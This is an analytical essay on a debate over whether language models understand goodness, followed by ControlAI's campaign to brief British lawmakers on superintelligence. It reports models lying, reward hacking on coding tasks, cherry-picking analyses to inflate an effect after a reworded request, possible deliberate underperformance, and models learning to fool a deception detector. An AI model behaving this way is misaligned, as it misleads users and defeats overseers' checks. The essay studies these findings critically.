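Alfour then asked about current language-model agents, supposing that they gained one of three new powers. Would they "Be enough to have a Decisive Strategic Advantage", and would they "Be a good thing to have"? davidad answered:

| New power | Enough for a decisive strategic advantage? | Good to have? |
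|---|---|---|
| Superpersuasion: convincing any of 90% of humans to do most things in under five minutes | 20–60% | Yes, but only if the models' morality becomes correspondingly robust |
| Autonomous androids, and factories that make more of them unsupervised | 5–15% | The same |
| Unsupervised recursive self-improvement, such as lowering a model's training error or raising its test scores | No, except by a path that also brings broad gains in ability | Yes |

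By robust, he meant that nobody could "jailbreak" the models into behaving badly.

The last row matters most for Alfour's politics. Self-improvement drives his forecasts of a race, and it is the only one of the three powers that davidad would welcome without a condition. The "no" is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that keeps lowering its own training error would normally get better at many things at once, so the exception covers the case that worries Alfour.

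### Knowing what is good and doing it

Alfour asked for examples of models that had grasped goodness, and said that models regularly lied to him. davidad agreed that they lied, but compared them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still gets exam questions wrong. Such a student makes different mistakes from someone who never understood, and improves faster with practice. davidad blamed much of the deception on hostile system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and on reinforcement learning (training by reward), which had rewarded cheating on coding tasks.

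Cataloguing the models' moral mistakes could test the calculus comparison, but davidad didn't offer a catalogue. He thinks existing benchmarks capture goodness badly and question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all. He said people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Talking to language models about goodness had restored his own confidence over the previous year. Alfour would accept impressions as evidence if they came from scoring models in many realistic moral situations, or from people both men recognised as exceptionally moral. He gave little weight to the impressions of someone who had spent a year adapting to the models he was judging.

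When Alfour asked what this concept of goodness was like, davidad described a cycle of opening up to information, taking it in, settling on a plan and acting, which he compared to a heat engine's cycle. At that level of detail, the description fits any competent decision-maker, including a dishonest one.

davidad did cite one line of research. In "emergent misalignment", developers train a model to misbehave on a narrow task and it starts misbehaving much more widely. davidad reasoned that models must be able to generalise good conduct in the same way. Alfour said it was hard to express how little he cared about this work, which was too quick, because it does suggest that models treat many kinds of bad behaviour as related. But a model that had only learned how humans group good and bad things would generalise in the same way. The result also shows how little training it takes to turn a model's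 conduct around.

One commenter on the dialogue described the gap more simply, saying that a model may know what good means and not care. The commenter added that systems of well-meaning models can still do harm, such as when one company's shipping agent deals with a scammer's agent.

### What would settle it

Alfour's objection to davidad's method applied to more than chatbots. He trusts people to reason about the world as it is with "one or two knobs" changed. Beyond that, he thinks, their conclusions depend on their psychology and on which explanations happened to occur to them. davidad replied that people who are committed to exploring will converge in the end. Alfour answered that many great thinkers had explored all their lives without converging, and davidad agreed that his claim was not about the human scale.

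They also disagreed about what human history shows. Alfour said that if morality were like computing integrals, it would have a canonical definition and whole classes of solved problems. davidad pointed out that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formalised the integral. He counted rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as early solutions to moral problems. In a later discussion he added that physicists still cannot reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, though an answer presumably exists. This comparison is too favourable to ethics, because physicists who disagree about quantum gravity still agree on the results of nearly every experiment anyone can run, while moral disagreement extends to ordinary decisions about birth, punishment and death.

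davidad asked what progress would persuade Alfour, who gave him a list. People would reliably solve coordination problems, including the failures of democracy. They would know how to bring up children, down to the right mix of punishment and encouragement. They would settle some of the old quandaries, such as euthanasia and prison, and the answers would become common knowledge without "mass LLM psychosis". Moral experts would accept a single way of breaking morality into parts, and moral guidance would work without guilt and peer pressure. davidad predicted that confusion about the classic dilemmas would be largely gone by 2032.

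This is a real prediction, but it has two weaknesses as a test. Developers would have to decide about self-improvement long before 2032. Also, if everyone talks to the same persuasive chatbots, agreement could spread even if the answers are wrong. Agreement among people who avoid the models would be much better evidence, and davidad wants some moral and mentally healthy people to stay uninfluenced by them.

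A quicker test would be to put the same moral questions to models from different developers, trained on different material. It would support davidad's thesis if they gave the same answers in every language and under every phrasing, including answers their makers disliked. Alfour expects the answers to vary with the prompt. A commenter reported that when asked in Russian, early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine and moralised more about drug use.

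Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #156 Part 2* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI coding agents data from published studies that had found no effect and pressed them to produce one. Claude and GPT-5 both refused, and Claude called it scientific fraud. When the researchers instead asked for the upper bound of plausible estimates, as "responsible uncertainty quantification", both models searched hundreds of analyses and picked the most favourable, tripling the effect in some cases. It looks as if the models had learned a rule tied to certain words, which is closer to Alfour's view. But an upper bound is a legitimate thing to ask for, and the models may have treated the request as such.

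davidad can also be generous in reading results. The same newsletter covers a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks related to making viruses. About 5% of those with chatbots completed all three core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet. davidad congratulated the models, perhaps half in jest, on deliberately underperforming to prevent misuse. Mowshowitz thought the trial was too small to show much and noted that about 40% of participants had never uploaded an image to a chatbot. If the models *had* underperformed on purpose, they would have been deceiving their users, however good the cause.

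### How chatbots change the people who use them

Alfour said he had expected long conversations with chatbots to win davidad over. He was reluctant to psychoanalyse in public someone who had been answering his questions nicely for 45 minutes, so the two discussed how such conversations affect people in general.

He says people adapt to whatever they spend time with. They come to associate things they see together, develop a taste for differences within the material, and start imagining how their companions would react to a thought. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect anyone from this adaptation, and that it does most harm when the companion is not a reliable source of truth. Users who can't get anything intelligible out of a chatbot give up, so those who remain are the ones it suits, and the chatbot amplifies the parts of their personality that are least tied to reality. davidad accepted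 much of this. He said he had deliberately let himself adapt faster to extract more information from the models, and that he would have stayed away from them if he had put his own epistemic integrity first. He thought helping humanity through the transition justified this.

In the comments, Alfour called being "cognitively pwnd", or mentally captured, the default outcome for anyone who takes no precautions. His examples from outside AI included public intellectuals captured by their audiences and academics who waste their research on trendy topics. He argued that a detached attitude doesn't help, because someone who sees B follow A a thousand times will expect B after A anyway.

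davidad agreed that models had been strong enough to do this since 2024, and described taking a week away from them to talk to humans before deciding whether to go on. But he thought that becoming suspicious of one's own emotions after the fact would only create inner conflict. He advised users to shape the conversation while it is happening. They should insist on honesty without compromise and learn to detect ever subtler deceptions, so that they can push back and end up with an influence they endorse.

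Alfour called this advice "quite harmful". He argued that someone who stops noticing deceptions after pushing back for a long time has probably reached the limit of what they can notice. If a model really understood what is wrong with lying, it would not respond with subtler lies after a user objected to a couple of them. He compared davidad's method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI researchers' name for training a model against the tool they use to detect its misbehaviour, which can teach the model to evade detection.

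A chat doesn't retrain the model, so the comparison is loose, but the model does adapt to objections within the conversation. The research group FAR.AI tested the technique itself by training models against a detector that looks for signs of deception in their internal activity. Some models became honest, some stayed openly deceptive, and others learned to fool the detector through their wording or their internal activity. A strong penalty for deception, combined with a limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour, reliably produced honesty. Mowshowitz still wanted FAR.AI to stop, because the test was narrow and used models no bigger than Llama-3-70B. Pushing back can evidently produce either honesty or concealment, and a user who sees only the text may not be able to tell which.

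davidad replied that he had never claimed the deception goes away. He still met subtle deceptions every day and put them down to brittle reinforcement learning, with a more truth-seeking tendency underneath that free self-improvement would bring out. This makes his thesis hard to refute from conversation alone, because he counts the honesty as the model's nature and the lies as noise.

### Readers' reactions and a second dialogue

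One LessWrong user found the dialogue strange and under-discussed. He thought davidad understood extinction risk better than almost anyone. The user reasoned that if davidad was wrong, the Claude models had convinced an expert that they were safe to improve themselves, and the field should keep a reserve of researchers who never talk to models. If davidad was right, technical alignment was basically solved and alignment researchers could stop working on it.

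Others thought this dilemma too stark. One suggested that conversations with models are *some* evidence and that davidad was overconfident for ordinary reasons. Another said that people grow fond of whatever they study, as economists do of markets, and judge it too kindly while still knowing more about it than anyone else. A third doubted that talking with today's systems, however long, could show what would survive a change in how developers build them. The user who had posed the dilemma agreed that conclusive evidence was unlikely and that researchers could not stop work in practice. He also conceded that his summary might be unfair to davidad.

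davidad explained himself at greater length three days after the first dialogue. His questioner was tutor vals, the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety. Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, discuss the "basin", meaning the range of starting points from which a self-improving system would settle on goodness. davidad accepts that hitting it by chance would be almost impossible, because it takes an enormous amount of information to specify. But he thinks human literature contains that information, and that models trained on it start inside the basin. They can then write better training data for their successors, which write better data still.

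His evidence was that Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from AI, had ended up closer to goodness than OpenAI's o3, whose training relied more on human management and automatically checked rewards. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 the most aligned frontier model so far, "with many subtleties", and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, agreed but thought that level of alignment would not be enough to survive superintelligence. Comparing the two models can't show which part of the training was responsible, because models from different companies differ in too many ways.

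davidad's idea of a good outcome also differs from Alfour's. He thinks goodness is whatever the largest coalition of minds across possible universes would settle on, and he regards it as a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of most of the future. A commenter called the theory a "promissory note" and asked whether such a coalition was well defined, and whether its aims were compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge could therefore accept everything davidad says about the models and still want to stop them.

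Vals objected that many users had reported Opus 4.5 lying, and that a basin might have hidden ways out. Vals also argued that a pause would reduce the risk on anyone's view of the world, whereas davidad was relying on impressions. davidad answered that a model can have learned what is good without reliably acting on it, and can be in the basin without having reached the bottom.

In 2023 davidad had supported international governance and spoken for it at the Bletchley Park summit, but he now had little hope that it could bring about a pause. He argued that openly available reasoning models were close to dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, so the world needed good superintelligences soon to defend itself, for example by rewriting critical software so that it can be mathematically proven correct. A pause would leave the open models in circulation, but davidad was already building tools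 for that kind of software that Opus 4.5 could use, so at least some of the defence could begin without a more powerful model.

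## The campaign to inform lawmakers and the quarrel with the AI safety community

Alfour would prefer governments to ban superintelligence, and politicians must at least have heard of the danger to do that. ControlAI launched the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) in March 2025 to reach them, and Alfour says he originated it. Under the plan, people first draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and try to get each one to take a stance.

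ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that governments ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit precursors such as automated AI research. Companies would need a licence to develop advanced AI, and would have to show that a model won't use forbidden capabilities before they run it. Each country would first adopt these policies domestically, and if enough did so, pressure would build for a treaty.

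ControlAI tried this first on British lawmakers. In under three months, more than 20 of them publicly backed its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. But they signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is much milder than the plan. It notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It doesn't call for a ban, and Labour MPs who sign it are asking their own party's government to do what it had already promised.

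### The Spectre

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (February 2026), Alfour defended the plan and attacked the people who had advised against it. Experts had told ControlAI that superintelligence, extinction and binding rules were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can voice without losing standing. Some had recommended "current issues" instead. Alfour concluded that the experts "were wrong". By the time he wrote, ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers and 112 supported its campaign.

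He divides the work into four steps:

1. **Attention.** ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public and sends cold emails to politicians.
2. **Information.** It tells them about the situation, in texts such as *The Compendium* for the public and in person for politicians.
3. **Persuasion.** People come to care about the problem.
4. **Action.** They do something about it. One representative can do little alone, so ControlAI has to work out an action for each.

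Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, and says ControlAI skips it because people already care about staying alive. A commenter objected that persuasion normally means convincing someone that a claim is true, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference in definition. Anyone who believes that AI may soon kill them will care, but getting them to believe it is the hard part, and Alfour counts that as informing them. ControlAI's results suggest that informing people doesn't automatically convince them. About half of the lawmakers who take a meeting still don't sign, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), though some may have other reasons to keep their names off a list.

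Few people had told others about the risk of extinction, even if doing so is simple. Alfour's explanation is the Spectre, a pattern of incentives that keeps drawing people into doing something else. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join an AI company's safety team or, if that looks like a conflict of interest, a group that evaluates models. A policy expert can work for a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible, but he thinks they add up to ten years in which the people who knew about the danger didn't tell the public. He includes ControlAI in this pattern because it began with short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise".

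Hardly anything could count against this explanation. If readers wanted to object that Britain is only one country, or that a signature isn't a regulation, Alfour told them to consider why those were their first thoughts. He called both questions fair but put off answering them. Yet people can have reasons he doesn't list. One reader found the case for doom fairly solid but expected a ban to require control over hardware, software and perhaps private life, and felt that governments were already too eager for such control. That reader isn't avoiding the subject, and a better briefing on extinction wouldn't remove the worry.

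### What the signatures show

A critic on LessWrong counted 35 MPs among the 112 names, about 5% of the 650 in the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots that pose as therapists or encourage self-harm. The critic inferred that a decent number of MPs dislike AI in general and that 35 signatures are not hard to get. The critic also searched for five of the MPs at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate.

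Alfour answered that the critic had overlooked the briefings and two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction risk and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic apologised for forgetting the debates but gave them little weight, since the Lords has little power and debates five to ten issues every working day.

Experts had said that politicians could not hear about this subject, and the signatures of over a hundred politicians are good evidence against that. They are poor evidence that ControlAI's method works better than others, because nobody tried the alternatives alongside it. Another commenter noticed that the signature count also leaves out how many lawmakers ControlAI approached. If it wrote to 200 and 150 agreed to a meeting, it could probably reach most of Parliament with more staff. But if it wrote to every lawmaker, the 150 who agreed were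 the most curious, and the next 150 will be harder to get.

lgonza and a co-author later tried to supply a comparison. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7%. Roughly three people had done the work, starting without a single parliamentary contact. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, all of which they disclose. They set the campaign against eight others, including these three:

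| Campaign | Support | Time | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | Little public awareness of superintelligence |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 61% public support and well-connected leaders |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 lawmakers | About 5.5 years | Parliament had already adopted a net zero target |
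| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signatures on a motion, then an Act | 3.5 years | Most people accepted that climate change was real |

lgonza places ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures, since the People's Pledge signed up nearly twice as many MPs in less time, albeit with far more help. The Big Ask is the more useful comparison for anyone who wants a law. Its bill was in the government's programme 18 months after launch, because the campaign also had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

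The protest group PauseAI UK has also collected signatures, without using ControlAI's method. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the group started the year with one main organiser and got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter. This supports Alfour's belief that politicians will listen, but makes it less likely that they listen because of his four steps.

### Honesty, deepfakes and tone

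The critic's larger complaint was that Alfour had treated people at evaluation groups and moderate think tanks as morally compromised for not following a method he hadn't shown to be better. The critic thought the experts were wrong if they had told ControlAI to campaign about deepfakes, but that it was not yet clear whether they were wrong if they had told it to seek more money for Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Lake's speech even relied on experiments by Apollo, one of the evaluation groups that Alfour regards as a distraction.

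Alfour accused the critic of "errors at basic reading comprehension" and of having got "triggered", then gave a better answer. He said his main point was that a cluster of organisations had avoided talking about extinction, and that many people consider this dishonest if the staff privately fear it, whatever the results. He gave the example of an AI Security Institute report on AI trends that didn't mention extinction. This argument works without the 112 signatures, but it assumes that the staff privately fear extinction, and plenty of people who test or study models put the risk far lower than Alfour does.

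Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused ControlAI of dishonesty in return. He called its deepfakes campaign misleading, with cherry-picked statistics and no real arguments, though he didn't name a false statistic. He guessed that the campaign's true purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud and non-consensual pornography much easier, that a campaign page for the public isn't "written in LessWrong English", and that the arguments were in a separate report. He didn't defend the statistics, but asked how big a problem Habryka thought the campaign had made deepfakes seem. He also said he didn't much care about having made Habryka "feel bad online". ControlAI's leaders have since called the campaign "a sincere effort", though Alfour's remark about funding suggests that concern about deepfakes wasn't the only reason for it.

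Someone else divided political acts into fake ones, like signing a vague statement, and real ones, like passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. In this view, information may be enough to get politicians to do the fake ones, but they will do the real ones only if they accept the whole worldview behind them. Alfour said this was easy to say in hindsight, once the signatures had been collected but no such laws had passed. He asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "hard", since he wants a series of public acts that get steadily harder. That strategy is reasonable, and it should be judged by the later acts.

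Many readers were impressed, including the director of a French think tank that does similar work. Another reader had considered such campaigns a desperate last resort but now thought the odds were better. A third thought ControlAI was perhaps one order of magnitude from success but that Alfour could have been more diplomatic, especially since he had once succumbed to the Spectre himself. When a commenter told Alfour that his two main critics were his allies, his replies gave little sign that he agreed. Another commenter argued that the research he disparages helps his case, because companies can no longer tell politicians that nobody has looked for the danger.

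### Fifty million dollars

ControlAI next asked for much more money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give about a 10% chance of an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. The smaller sum would pay for around 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would also cover $16 million of advertisements, which they expect people to see about two billion times in the United States. To show that the work doesn't need rare talent, they cite Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

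They also count the public declarations that lawmakers make about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after a briefing, which is a stricter measure than signatures. In Britain, lawmakers had made 21 declarations when the campaign had 120 supporters, so at least 99 supporters had signed without making one.

The piece's original title promised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. A reader called this clickbait, since the only support for the number was a footnote saying it came "mostly" from "gut feeling", and nothing explained why the higher figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Others found the complaint odd, since people on the forum constantly put numbers on hunches. One author explained that two of them had guessed separately and got similar answers. Their agreement adds little, because two colleagues who run the same campaign on the same data will tend to agree.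 They later changed the title.

The footnote lists six things that have to go right, which makes it more useful than the number. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates must hold, and it must keep raising money. The issue must become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries. Public debate must stay focused on extinction. Finally, the great powers must join the ban, or the countries that do join must be able to deter the rest. To get 10% overall, each step needs an average chance of about 68% once the earlier ones have succeeded, which seems generous for the last three.

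Miotti and colleagues think the campaign can be cheap because almost nobody wants to die, whereas American fights over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions. But AI companies only have to argue that extinction is unlikely, and they have plenty of chances to do so. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters over five quarters, compared with about one for ControlAI. Miotti and colleagues expect the companies to spread doubt whether or not ControlAI gets the money.

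One reader feared that the campaign would be dangerous if it succeeded. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI after hearing that AI might destroy humanity, and governments that hear the same may decide to build the weapon first. An author replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research, while democratic decisions involve many more people and should be more cautious. The worry is still hard to dismiss, partly because Alfour's own work on geopolitics describes superpowers racing once they see what superintelligence could do for them. Politicians have to understand both that it would be enormously powerful and that nobody could control it, because a politician who remembers only the power is worse than one who was never briefed.

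### How bluntly to begin

The French director returned to the subject in a mid-2026 essay, arguing that political will is the bottleneck. Companies were failing to apply even well-known safety practices, the director argued, so enforcing those practices mattered more than finding new ones. By the director's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. Only about three had gone as far as the director wanted. Alfour and the director agree on most of this, including that think tanks censor themselves.

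Miotti and colleagues disagree with the director about how much one meeting achieves. They write that a single honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support. The director cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and expects almost nothing from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff. In the director's view, policymakers need to hear the same thing several times from people who don't work together. ControlAI similarly thinks the public must see a message seven to ten times just to remember it. A lawmaker's signature at the end of a briefing shows that the lawmaker agreed that day, which is compatible with both views.

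Other organisations think it is a mistake to open with extinction. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They hoped it would gain them access to officials, and worried that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole submission. The director spent two weeks deciding, then refused to sign and sent a separate submission that named the risks. ControlAI's experience with individual British lawmakers is evidence against the groups' fear, but it is weaker evidence about officials who must agree on a text with dozens of governments. The director still thinks bluntness in a first meeting is sometimes a mistake.

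### What Britain has done since

Alfour expected support to "snowball". Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the number of British supporters passed 100 in December 2025. It rose from 112 in February to 125 in May, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave it as "over 125" in August. Growth was faster elsewhere. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March. By August, more than 400 had been briefed across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and the campaign had over 30 Canadian supporters. Miotti credits the campaign with leading to the two Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

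In Britain the campaign moved on to harder requests. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and the Commons had not considered it by early May. In July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading a push through ControlAI for formal recognition of AI as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

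On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI wrote the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This is much better evidence for Alfour's case than the 112 signatures were, because these people asked for a ban, which is a more demanding measure. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

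On 30 November Burnham took up part of the argument. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. They do not include a ban on superintelligence. The announcement mentions only one bill, the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend, so it offers the 125 no binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

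ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Burnham attributed his concern to recent conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, one of the bodies Alfour had accused of avoiding the subject. The Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ControlAI gives lawmakers much the same warning and adds that AI could cause human extinction.
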